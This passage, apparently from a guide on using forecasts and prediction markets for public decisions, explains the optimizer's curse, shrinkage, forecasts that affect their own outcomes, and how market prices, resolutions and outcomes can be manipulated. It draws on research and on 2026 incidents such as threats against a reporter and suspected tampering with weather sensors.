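| Ordinary scores, best forecast always wins | Forecasters don't exploit their influence | Lying about a rejected option can pay |
| Score divided by the action's probability | A credible lottery with known odds for every action; risk-neutral forecasters | Sometimes picks a worse option; very large payments for unlikely actions |
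| Contracts that pay $1 divided by the probability | The same | Organiser's possible loss has no known limit, unless insurers take the risk |
| Bonus for one expert's recommendation | One expert knows enough; the organiser can put a value on results | No tested forecast for rejected options; pays for luck |
| Zero-sum scoring | All forecasters know the same facts | Little reward for research; tested only in a toy environment |
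| Scoring a proxy | An informative signal with independent errors; no collusion | Weaker incentives, or higher payments to make up for them |
| Boutilier's compensation rule | The organiser knows what each decision is worth to each expert; the outcome is visible whatever she decides | Payments as large as the experts' stakes; needs a lottery too if the outcome depends on the action |

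## Choosing among proposals without being misled by the highest forecast

Even honest, well-paid forecasters make errors, and the highest forecast tends to be an overestimate. Suppose the council asks residents how to make the buses more punctual and gets 100 proposals. A panel forecasts how many percentage points each one would add to the share of buses that run on time. The proposals' true effects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The forecast errors also average zero, but with a standard deviation of 2 points. Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the errors are independent of the true effects.

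The variance of the forecasts is then 1² + 2² = 5, so their standard deviation is 2.24 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning proposal's expected forecast is 2.51 × 2.24, or 5.6 points. Its expected true effect is only 1.1 points.

In auctions, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it, which is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the same problem affects anyone who picks the option with the best estimate and takes that estimate at face value, even if the estimates are unbiased.

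### How much to shrink a forecast

Write *T* for a proposal's true effect and *F* for its forecast, which is *T* plus an error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true effects and τ that of the errors. We want a number *k* that makes *kF* the best guess of *T*. The remainder, *T* − *kF*, must be unrelated to *F*, or the forecast would contain information that the guess had ignored. Setting their covariance to zero gives

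σ² − *k*(σ² + τ²) = 0, so *k* = σ² / (σ² + τ²).

Here *k* is 1/(1 + 4), or one-fifth, so with normal distributions, proposals forecast at *F* have an average true effect of *F*/5. This holds for the winner too, because the council chose it using only the forecasts. Multiplying a forecast by *k* is called shrinkage.

| Number of proposals | Winner's expected forecast | Winner's expected true effect | Gap | Best true effect available |
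|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 3.24 |

Going from 100 proposals to 1,000 adds 1.6 points to the winner's forecast but only 0.3 to its true effect. The winner is still the best choice, since every other proposal has a lower forecast and so a lower expected effect.

If the average proposal has an effect of μ instead of zero, and the forecasts are too high by η on average, the best guess becomes μ + *k*(*F* − η − μ). The council subtracts η from the forecast and then moves the result most of the way back to μ.

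Shrinkage can change the ranking when some forecasts are more accurate than others. A forecast of 5 points with an error of 2 shrinks to 1 point, while a forecast of 3 points with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.5. Correcting only for bias can lead to worse choices. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives an example with ten options whose estimates are accurate except for being 2 too high, and ten whose estimates are very noisy but almost unbiased. Subtracting the bias lowers the reliable estimates, so options with noisy estimates are chosen more often, and the chosen option is worth about 0.4 less on average.

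The formula suits raw estimates, such as the output of a consultant's model, but some forecasts need no shrinking. A skilled forecaster who knows that most bus proposals achieve little may forecast 1.1 points from the same evidence. For her forecasts *k* is 1, so multiplying them by one-fifth would correct them twice. Comparing the spread of forecasts with the spread of past effects can help show whether the forecasts need shrinking. If past changes to the buses rarely had an effect of more than 2 points, a panel that often forecasts 5 hasn't allowed for its own errors.

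### Estimating the factor from a resolution record

Past winners' results can fall short of their forecasts both because the forecasters were optimistic and because the highest forecast was picked. Subtracting the average shortfall from future forecasts treats all of it as optimism. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions with three to ten options each. The winners fell short of their estimates by 45 units in total, of which about 20 came from general optimism in the estimates and the rest from picking the highest. Standard methods applied to the winners alone attributed all 45 to optimism.

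A better method uses the forecasts for every proposal, including the rejected ones. For each past round, it subtracts the average forecast of all the proposals from both the winner's forecast and the winner's result. It then fits a straight line predicting the second difference from the first. The slope estimates *k*. The intercept estimates the lean, and is negative if the forecasts were too high. This works even though nobody knows how the losers would have done, as long as the council chose by forecast alone. If it also listened to the engineers, and they were good judges, the winners will have done better than their forecasts suggest.

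With 50 past winners from rounds of ten, the slope has a standard error of about 0.1 even if the council measures every result perfectly, so if the estimate is 0.2, the true slope could easily be 0.1 or 0.3. Using 50 randomly chosen proposals instead would reduce the standard error to about 0.06, because their forecasts are more spread out. The random draws that provide causal estimates can also be used to estimate the slope.

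Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also applied their own method to 5,610 highway contracts that California awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, but the state ultimately paid $27.65 billion, 11% more. The method repeatedly fills in missing results with its current best estimates, then re-estimates the systematic bias and the noise. They attributed 67% of the overrun to picking the lowest bid and 24% to systematic bias (95% interval: zero to 45%), leaving 9% unexplained.

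If this is right, penalising optimistic bidders would remove only a small part of the overrun. But the estimate of bidders' tendency to bid low comes from just 131 single-bidder contracts. Contractors with rivals have more reason to bid low and charge for changes later, so this tendency may well account for more of the overrun than estimated.

### Margins, second forecasts and trials

Suppose adopting a proposal costs as much as one point of punctuality is worth. If *k* is one-fifth, a forecast of 5 points shrinks to 1, so the council should adopt the winner only if its forecast is at least 5 points. In general, if the average proposal does nothing, the forecast has to exceed the cost divided by *k*. The council should set this minimum before it sees the forecasts. A council that adopts anything with a forecast above 1 point will lose money on most of what it adopts.

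A lead over the runner-up means less than it seems to. If one proposal's forecast is 2 points higher than another's, its expected true effect is only 0.4 points higher, and it has about a 62% chance of being the better one. With a lead of 5 points, the chance is about 79%. The curse is milder when the options really are far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* their paper, consider three options with evenly spaced true values. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the errors, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. If the spacing is twice as large, the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original paper had put the first overestimate at 0.22, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

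A second forecast can replace the formula. If another panel, whose errors are independent of the first panel's, assesses the winning proposal, its forecast will average 1.1 points, the proposal's expected true effect. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) recommends using one measure to choose an option and another to estimate its value.

The second panel can also improve the choice. If it assesses the ten highest-ranked proposals and the council picks the one with the best average of the two forecasts, the expected true effect rises from 1.1 points to about 1.4. Those ten extra forecasts raise it nearly as much as collecting 900 more proposals would. But the winning proposal's average is also too high, because the council chose it for being the highest. Averaging two forecasts halves the variance of the error, so this average needs to be shrunk to one-third of its value.

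The two panels' errors must be independent. If half the variance of those errors comes from an engineers' report that both panels have read, the second panel's forecast for the winner will average 3.4 points instead of 1.1. The council should therefore hide the first panel's forecasts from the second panel and, if possible, give the second panel different sources.

The other option is to try the winner on a few routes first. Suppose one point of punctuality is worth $500,000 a year and adoption also costs $500,000 a year. The best guess is that the winner would add 1.12 points, so adopting it immediately has an expected gain of $60,000 a year. Its true effect is uncertain, with a variance of 0.8. A trial that measures the effect with a standard error of 1 point would reduce this variance to 0.44. The trial would therefore move the best guess by an amount with a variance of 0.36, or a standard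 deviation *s* of 0.6 points.

If the best guess is now *d* above the cost, the expected gain from deciding after the trial is

*d* Φ(*d*/*s*) + *s* φ(*d*/*s*),

where Φ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below the given value and φ is the height of its bell curve there. This comes to 0.30 points, compared with 0.12 without the trial. The difference is worth about $90,000 a year, because the council can now drop the proposal if it does badly. A second forecast with the usual error of 2 points would be worth about half as much, and a panel costs only a few thousand dollars.

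The same trial would add only about $6,000 a year for a proposal with a forecast of 10 points. That forecast shrinks to 2 points, which is still so far above the cost that the trial would rarely change the decision. More forecasting is worth buying when the best guess is close to the point where the decision changes and the new information could move it past that point. The council should also count the benefits it would lose by delaying a good proposal for a three-month trial.

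The winner's curse also affects trials. Online companies often test many changes and launch those that do best. Mudd and colleagues (2025) point out that if the same experiment is used both to choose a change and to estimate its effect, the estimate will be too high. The bias is larger when the results are noisier or the threshold for launch is higher, and smaller when the change's true effect is large. If the council tries ten proposals and adopts the best, it should adjust that proposal's estimated effect downward or test it again.

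### How a measure fails under selection

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The winner's curse is an example of the mildest, in which choosing a high score also selects for noise. Shrinkage corrects for this if the errors are roughly normal.

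Collecting more proposals can make the choice worse if a few forecasts contain very large errors. Suppose one forecast in 100 contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds between 20 and 100 points. Ten proposals probably include no blunder, and the one with the highest forecast has an expected true effect of about 0.6 points. With 100 proposals, there is a 63% chance of at least one blunder. A proposal that wins because of a blunder is no better than average, so the expected effect falls to about 0.4. With 1,000 proposals, one with a blunder is almost certain to win, and the expected effect is close to 0.1.

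*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general version of this. If very large errors are, in a precise sense, more common than equally large true values, then among the top scores a higher score goes with a lower true value. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also allow the errors to depend on the true value. In one of their cases, the worst options have the largest errors, and choosing options with ever higher scores drives the expected true value towards its minimum. They built that case to make a mathematical point, and they say nobody has surveyed how often real measures have such errors. In the meantime, a council can use medians and have someone check any forecast far outside the range of past results.

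A measure can also fail in extreme cases that fall outside past experience. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The relationship between height and skill was real, but it was observed in people of ordinary heights. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this kind of failure harder to anticipate than noise, because the relationship can change suddenly. If removing one bus stop in ten has made buses more punctual, a proposal to remove half of them may get a very high forecast that no past case supports. A second panel may extrapolate in the same way, so a small trial is a better safeguard. The council could also consider only proposals within the range of what cities have tried, and choose one with a high forecast.

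Finally, a proposal can improve a measure without serving the measure's purpose. Adding ten minutes to every timetable would make nearly all the buses punctual, but no passenger would arrive sooner. The forecast could be accurate, so shrinkage, second panels and trials would not reveal the problem. The only remedy is to examine how the proposal is supposed to work, or to forecast something closer to the purpose, such as average journey times. The next section covers Manheim and Garrabrant's last category, people who exploit these failures deliberately.

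### Forecasts that affect their own outcome

So far the forecasts have influenced only which proposal the council picks. A published forecast can also change how well a proposal works. Suppose the council is considering an express bus line that will pay its way only if local employers buy passes for their staff, and the employers read the forecast before deciding. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of success after the council publishes a forecast of *p*:

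*f*(*p*) = 20% if *p* is below 50%, and 80% if *p* is 50% or more.

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. The bus line has two, 20% and 80%. Suppose the alternative is a ticketing app with a 50% chance of success whatever anyone publishes. If the panel publishes 20% for the bus line, the council will choose the app. The 20% is accurate, since the line would have had a 20% chance after that forecast. But 80% would have been accurate too, and if the panel had published it, the council would have chosen the line and had an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) argues more generally that several forecasts may be equally correct, so choosing between them requires considering people's welfare as well as accuracy.

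Forecasts can also fulfil themselves through the decisions they inform. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients. It uses a model to forecast six-month survival and treats only those with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours, which have the worst prospects, respond best to radiotherapy. With some invented numbers:

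| | Forecast, from years when everyone had treatment | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, still treated | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour, no longer treated | 30% | 15% |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because the policy has halved survival in the group with the low forecast. A hospital that checked only this would conclude that the model was a success. A calibration check would reveal a problem, since 15% survived instead of the forecast 30%. But if the hospital updates the model with the new data, it will forecast 15%, the doctors will continue to withhold treatment, and the forecast will be accurate every year.

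The paper also proves that, in a simple setting where the old policy treated everyone alike, a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nobody's outcome. A good resolution record therefore doesn't show that the decisions were good. The hospital needs a randomised comparison or one of the other causal methods to find out whether they were.

### What the theory proves about accuracy

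Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to them can falsify them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that an accurate forecast exists under certain conditions, one of which is that *f* has no sudden jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learning algorithm can find calibrated forecasts efficiently even if *f* does jump, provided the algorithm may choose its forecasts partly at random.

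Perdomo also shows that these forecasts can be useless. Suppose whatever probability forecasters publish becomes the true one, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Then a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst of any forecast they could publish. A forecast of 0% or 100% would also be perfectly calibrated and would score zero.

Rewarding accuracy doesn't reliably produce a fixed point either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one, so the chance of a run is

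*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, but a forecaster who wants the best Brier score should publish 100%. That makes the chance of a run 94.6%, so her expected score is 0.054 (lower is better). Her best low forecast is 3%, which makes the true chance 8% and gives an expected score of about 0.078. She would therefore score better by making a bank run likely than by making one unlikely, and she would misstate the risk in either case.

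Even when there is only one fixed point, a forecaster can sometimes score better by publishing a different number. Suppose *f*(*p*) is 24% plus one-fifth of *p*, so that the only fixed point is 30%. Publishing 23% lowers the true chance to about 29% and gives the forecaster a slightly better expected Brier score, because a less likely event is easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one with no ties for the best report) rewards a report that isn't a fixed point in some cases like this. They also prove that under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts of 0% and 100%, which the proof doesn't cover.

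For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the forecast's error as small as the organiser likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The rule is impractical because the same mistake might cost the forecaster millions of dollars near one probability and only a few cents near another. Under this rule, the forecaster also prefers either the highest or the lowest fixed point. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. Those cases were random and highly simplified, so the figure is only a rough guide to real questions.

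Markets do better on this point. If each trader has only a small influence on the price, none can gain much by changing the outcome, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price ends up close to a fixed point. However, that fixed point may not be a good one, and a market on the express bus line could settle at 20% as easily as at 80%.

The simplest precaution is to keep the forecasts private until the people who could react to them have made their decisions. If the council can't do that, it can ask the panel for *f*, the chance of success if the council publishes 20%, 50% or 80%. The council would then see that the line's prospects depend on the employers, and could ask them to commit to buying passes before it chooses a proposal. Asking for forecasts conditional on each action stops them from affecting the outcome through the council's own choice but, as Hudson notes, introduces the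 steering problem that joint scoring is meant to solve.

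## Guarding against manipulation of prices, resolutions and outcomes

Suppose the contractor who would build scheme B will make $200,000 if the council picks it. The market gives A a 60% chance of cutting injuries and B a 45% chance, and the council has promised to build whichever has the higher price. The contractor can come out ahead by trading until B has the higher price, as long as he loses less than $200,000 on the trades. People who have already bet on a scheme can profit from their bets by getting the injury count altered, or by making the scheme succeed or fail.

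### What it costs to move a price

Suppose the council pays traders $10,000 times the amount by which they improve the Brier score, as in the earlier example of the two developers. If the current prices are right, raising B from 45% to 61% costs the contractor an average of $256 (0.16² × $10,000). For this to cost him as much as he stands to gain, the council would have to raise the multiplier from $10,000 to about $7.8 million.

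He can do even better by pushing A from 60% down to 20%. The council then builds B, cancels the market on A and refunds his trades, so he loses nothing. In an ordinary market, the question about A would eventually resolve and he would lose 0.4² × $10,000, or $1,600 on average. He still risks that loss if other traders restore A's price before the market closes. But a trader who can afford to raise A only to 30% would also be refunded, so she has little reason to try. A lottery with a decision scoring rule would restore the manipulator's expected loss.

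A community forecast can be even cheaper to distort. In the earlier poll of five people, the median for A was 60% and the lowest forecast was 40%. If the contractor opens five fake accounts and enters 0% on each, the median drops to 20%. Taking the median doesn't protect the council against someone who controls half the entries. Giving more weight to people with good records helps, because new accounts have no record, though a patient manipulator could first build up good records on easier questions.

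### Hanson's case for welcoming manipulators

Hanson has long argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate. His *Rah Price Manipulators* describes them as noise traders, people whose trades carry no information about what a contract is worth. They lose money on average, and their losses attract better-informed traders. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, worked this out by adding a manipulator to the economist Albert Kyle's standard model of trading.

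The basic version of Kyle's model shows how this works. An engineer can pay to find out what the contract on A is really worth, which typically differs from the market's estimate by 10 cents (one standard deviation). She places one order. A dealer sees only the total of her order and everyone else's, and sets the price at his best estimate of the contract's value. If the uninformed orders vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts, her expected profit is half the product of the two standard deviations:

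½ × $0.10 × 1,000 = $50.

If the research costs $200, she won't do it. But if manipulators arrive and raise the standard deviation of the uninformed orders to 10,000 contracts, her expected profit rises to $500, so she does the research and trades on it. In this model, her trading removes half the variance of the price's error, so the typical error falls from 10 cents to about 7.

The dealer also has to allow for manipulation. If he expects the contractor to buy 8,000 contracts, he ignores the first 8,000 when setting the price. With the numbers above, each unexpected contract moves the price by 0.0005 cents. If the contractor buys 12,000, the price ends up 2 cents too high, and if he buys 4,000, it ends up 2 cents too low. The contractor can therefore succeed on a particular day, even though manipulation doesn't bias prices on average.

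The argument holds only if traders expect about the right amount of manipulation on average. If nobody suspects the contractor, his 8,000 contracts push the price up by 4 cents. Somebody must also be able to learn the truth for less than she can earn by trading on it, and must have enough money and time to trade before the deadline. She must also expect the market to pay out, which is doubtful if the manipulation may get it cancelled. A six-trader market on road junctions could meet none of these conditions.

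### Experiments in the laboratory

The first laboratory results favoured Hanson. In a 2006 experiment he published with Ryan Oprea and David Porter, manipulators failed to make prices less accurate, according to *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017). In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues then tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the market. They gave traders private information about simple assets and asked outsiders to forecast the assets' values from the prices alone. The prices reflected only part of what the traders knew, but they still improved the outsiders' forecasts significantly. In a second version, some traders cared what the outsiders forecast, and they tried to move prices. *Rah Price Manipulators* cites laboratory experiments as confirmation that such attempts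 don't reduce accuracy.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, got the opposite result. Manipulators who had plenty of money and no aim except manipulation destroyed the market's ability to combine information and misled the people who forecast from it. They mainly distorted trade prices, rather than the offers still waiting for a buyer or seller. An organiser who looks at those offers as well as the last price may therefore notice that something is wrong.

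These results are compatible if a manipulator's success depends on whether honest traders can outspend them. The contractor would probably have more money to spend than the people who live near the junctions.

### Attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied attacks on real exchanges. On 15 October 2004, one trader's sales on TradeSports cut the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Five minutes after the attack began, the price no longer differed significantly from its earlier level. After a 13-point fall a month earlier, the price took about 45 minutes to recover once the selling stopped.

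The October attack involved about $20,000, and the trader would have lost a little over a tenth of that by buying the contracts back immediately. The attack failed as price manipulation, but Rhode and Strumpf point out that it may have succeeded as publicity. The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, was among the papers that covered it. The same three minutes would also be enough to win a road contract if they came just before the market closed.

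Between 1880 and 1944, people in New York, including party officials, bet heavily on elections. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 newspaper accusations of outright manipulation. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around an alleged Democratic attack and fell back within days. When they added state and city races, the price was still above its earlier range five days later. Accusations aren't proof, and genuine news may have caused some of the movements. But the slower recovery in local races suggests that prices in a market on local roads might also be slow to recover from manipulation.

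In 2000, one of the two researchers tried to manipulate prices himself by making 11 trades on the presidential race in the Iowa Electronic Markets. He used a digit of the Dow Jones share index to choose which party to back. He spent $3,116, about 2% of the total trading, and mostly traded late in the evening, when few people were watching. On average, half of the price change disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

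### A test on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, the play-money exchange that later hosted the coin markets. In each of 817 yes-or-no markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points or left it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the average price of the markets pushed up and that of the markets pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days (95% interval: 2.9 to 8.2).

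Some kinds of market recovered faster than others:

| Gap after one week | Lower, or no | Higher, or yes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 8.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 8.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Same question on Metaculus | 7.7 points | 5.3 points |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level, though all three are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted. The effect of a Metaculus forecast makes sense, because traders who can look up an independent estimate have less reason to take the market price as evidence. In the researchers' simulations, traders who adopted the market price as their own belief never undid a push. Eleven traders who ignored the price undid only about 40% of it, because they were too risk-averse to bet enough to undo the rest.

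This may explain the contrast with the Iowa experiment. The Iowa market had about a thousand active traders, all of whom could read the polls. The Manifold markets had 27 traders on average, and many were on questions that nobody else was forecasting. The Iowa experiment also had only 11 trades on one election, so a small lasting effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements, while the 817 Manifold markets are enough to detect it.

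The markets were also easy to move, since the researchers left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points. In a follow-up, they moved 110 markets by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72, using a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. Prices again recovered only partly over six days, but the sample was too small to show whether real money made much difference. A determined manipulator could probably do better than the researchers, who traded only once in each market.

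### A test of conditional markets

None of those markets guided a decision. Teschner and colleagues tested whether refunds tempt traders to lie even when they have no interest in which option wins, as with the expert who understated one developer's chances. They set up two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black balls, and ran a market for each urn on whether a black ball would be drawn from it. The traders knew how many black balls each urn held. In the main version, a computer drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the other market.

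In the first experiment, 398 people traded alone for eight rounds. When lying could pay, the two prices were off by about 6 points more in total than when the prices had no effect on the draw. Over all rounds, the worse urn had the higher price 22% of the time, compared with 17% to 19% in the versions that gave no reason to lie. The effect is small, given that lying paid about five times as much as honesty. But the average participant earned only $2.49 for about 15 minutes' work, and professional traders would have more reason to look for a way to profit by lying.

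Teschner and colleagues also tried choosing the urn by a lottery that favoured the higher price. This didn't noticeably reduce lying, and it picked the worse urn 40% of the time. That lottery was much more random than the 5% lotteries in earlier sections, so the result is little guide to how much a milder lottery would worsen decisions.

In the second experiment, 186 people traded in pairs, so that one could undo the other's lie. The researchers concluded that this eliminated manipulation, but their data are too imprecise to show that. The total error was 0.6 points lower when the prices decided the draw, with a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 9 points higher, which includes the 6-point effect they had found for lone traders. And since none of these traders cared which urn won, the experiment can't show how a contractor would behave. According to the same paper, two of the same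 researchers had found manipulation in an earlier experiment on conditional markets where traders did have an outside interest in the decision.

### Threats against a reporter

A trader can also change how the question resolves instead of manipulating its price. On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and hurt nobody. Polymarket traders who had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day began to argue about whether this missile counted under the rules. NDTV (2026) reported that follow-up bets totaled more than $7 million and that some people stood to win over $1 million. Calcalist's *I knew I had reported accurately and would not change it* put the whole bet at $23 million.

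Fabian then received messages asking him to change his report. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one, sent five days after the report, that read, "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie." Fabian (2026) describes death threats from people who had money on the question. He was also offered bribes, according to Calcalist, but refused to change the report. Polymarket blocked the accounts of users who had threatened him and said it would pass their details to the authorities.

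Sending a threat takes little effort, and a successful one could have been worth a million dollars to the sender. Fabian hadn't agreed to settle anybody's bet, and he didn't know about the market until the messages arrived. An organiser who relies on news reports can reduce this danger by requiring several independent ones, so that threatening a single reporter achieves nothing. Reports on different websites aren't independent if they all repeat one correspondent's post.

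### Suspicious temperatures in Paris

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in a city on a given day. For Paris, the reading came from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor jumped to 22°C at about 7 p.m. on 6 April, after averaging 18°C that afternoon, and then dropped back. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. On 15 April the sensor reached 22°C again, four degrees above the previous day, and a user won $20,000.

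Members of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, noticed both jumps. The national weather service, Météo-France, examined the data and inspected the station, then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) found that betting on each of those days was more than double that month's usual amount for Paris temperatures. NPR (2026) reported that a trader deleted their account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

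People on online forums speculated about a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but when these reports appeared on 23 April, the police were still investigating and nobody had confirmed the cause. The timing of the bets is suspicious but doesn't prove that the winners touched the sensor. Mamudi (2026), in *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, reported that in July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket.

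Using more than one sensor helps the organiser detect tampering and limit its effect. If three sensors read 17.8°C, 18.1°C and 22°C because someone heated the third, the average is 19.3°C but the median is only 18.1°C. A cheat would have to heat two sensors at once to control the median. The organiser has to choose the sensors and the formula before betting starts, because even sensors nobody has tampered with disagree a little, and traders will argue for whichever reading suits them. Waiting a few days before paying out would give people like the members of Infoclimat time to raise an alarm, but it would also tie up everyone's money for longer.

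The council can also make tampering less profitable by changing the contract. Suppose someone holds 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if serious injuries fall from 100 to 90 or below. If the count stands at 91, persuading a police clerk to reclassify one injury as slight is worth $10,000. With an index contract that pays one cent for each percentage point of the fall, the same change is worth $100. No single injury then decides the whole payout, although someone who could change 30 injuries would still gain.

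### Traders who know or control the outcome

Some people know what will happen because they are planning it. In late March 2026, CNN reported that a trader had made nearly $1 million on Polymarket in two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. Kennedy and colleagues write that this led to suspicions of insider trading. Axios had earlier reported a huge profit from a bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

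A run of successful bets doesn't prove that a trader had secret information. If a million people each made five unrelated bets, each with a 10% chance of winning, about ten people would win all five by luck, and a reporter would notice those ten. To tell skill or inside knowledge from luck, an investigator needs a record of the trader's losing bets and evidence that the winning bets came just before secret decisions.

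Even if the suspicion is correct, such a trader hasn't manipulated the outcome and has probably made the price more accurate. The harm is that the other side can learn of a coming attack from the price. A road scheme usually has no such secret to protect, and an engineer who trades on what she knows about drainage helps the council.

A trader becomes dangerous when she can change the result she is betting on. Suppose a question asks whether scheme A will be finished on time, and the market gives it a 70% chance. A site manager spends $1,500 on 5,000 contracts that pay $1 each if it is late. If she then delays the work past the deadline, she makes $3,500. A delay would be easy to cause and would look like the ordinary delays on other building sites. A councillor with a deciding vote has a similar conflict. If she has bought 10,000 contracts on A at 50 cents and they are worth 60 cents, she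 expects to make $1,000 if the council builds A and nothing if it doesn't. This gives her a reason to vote for A even if another scheme is better.

### Choosing defences

A position limit would reduce the site manager's temptation. If she could stake only $500, she would buy 1,667 contracts and make $1,167 from the delay, which may not be worth risking her job for. Limits do less to protect prices. The Iowa exchange capped each person's investment at $500, and prices there recovered quickly, but nobody knows whether the limit helped. A $500 limit wouldn't have affected Rasooly and Rozzi, since they moved real-money prices with trades that averaged $15.72.

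Limits also restrict the people who would correct a manipulated price. PredictIt, which capped stakes, did worst of the markets that Crane and Strumpf compared, although one election isn't enough to establish that the cap was the cause. Without identity checks, a limit may favour the manipulator. If the limit is $500 per account, the contractor can spend $10,000 through 20 accounts, while six honest residents with one account each can spend only $3,000 between them.

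Identity checks fix that problem and make it possible to investigate someone who deletes an account after a suspicious win. They would also make it harder to run large numbers of automated accounts. (The next section covers bots and strategic trading in the Optimism trial.) But an engineer who thinks her employer's design is bad may not want to bet against it under her own name. The organiser can partly solve this by having an outside firm check traders' identities and withhold their names from the council unless there is an investigation. Identity checks still wouldn't stop the contractor from asking friends to trade for him.

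Averaging the price over time is a good defence against a brief attack. If the contractor pushes A down by 16 points for one hour, the average over 30 days changes by only 0.02 points. Averaging protects much less against a lasting push. If a market behaves like the ones on Manifold, a single 5-point push at the start of the 30 days would shift the average by 3.5 to 4 points. A long average also includes prices from before the latest news, which is a serious drawback if an engineers' report comes out in the final week.

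As the section on conditional forecasts explained, the council should measure prices after the last news and just before it votes. This favors a short window, but prices are easier to manipulate over a short window. One compromise is to publish all the news first, then average the price over the next two or three days and vote at the end. The council can also pay for more trading during those days, so that traders can earn more by correcting a bad price. This also makes manipulation more expensive for the contractor, but Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a manipulated price change of a given size may last longer in a large market, because it costs other traders more to undo and looks more like informed trading.

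Trading records can help the council decide whether to trust a price. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed every transaction over two years in a market on the 2012 US presidential election and identified distinct trading strategies. Rasooly and Rozzi describe that study as covering an apparent attempt at manipulation. If one account has made most of the sales of A, with no news to explain them, the council can postpone the vote and ask another panel. But it needs a written rule for when to do so. Otherwise officials will find something suspicious in any price they dislike, and a trader who expects to lose could make suspicious trades to delay the decision.

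The most obvious defence is to ban trading by people who control the outcome. For the road schemes, that would cover the contractors, the councillors, the police staff who compile the injury table and whoever rules on disputes. The ban would also exclude some of the best-informed people, and allowing insiders to trade was one of Hanson's remedies for misleading conditional prices. But many insiders don't control the outcome, so the ban needn't cover them. For example, an engineer who reviewed the drainage plan but has no part in building it can trade with little risk of manipulation.

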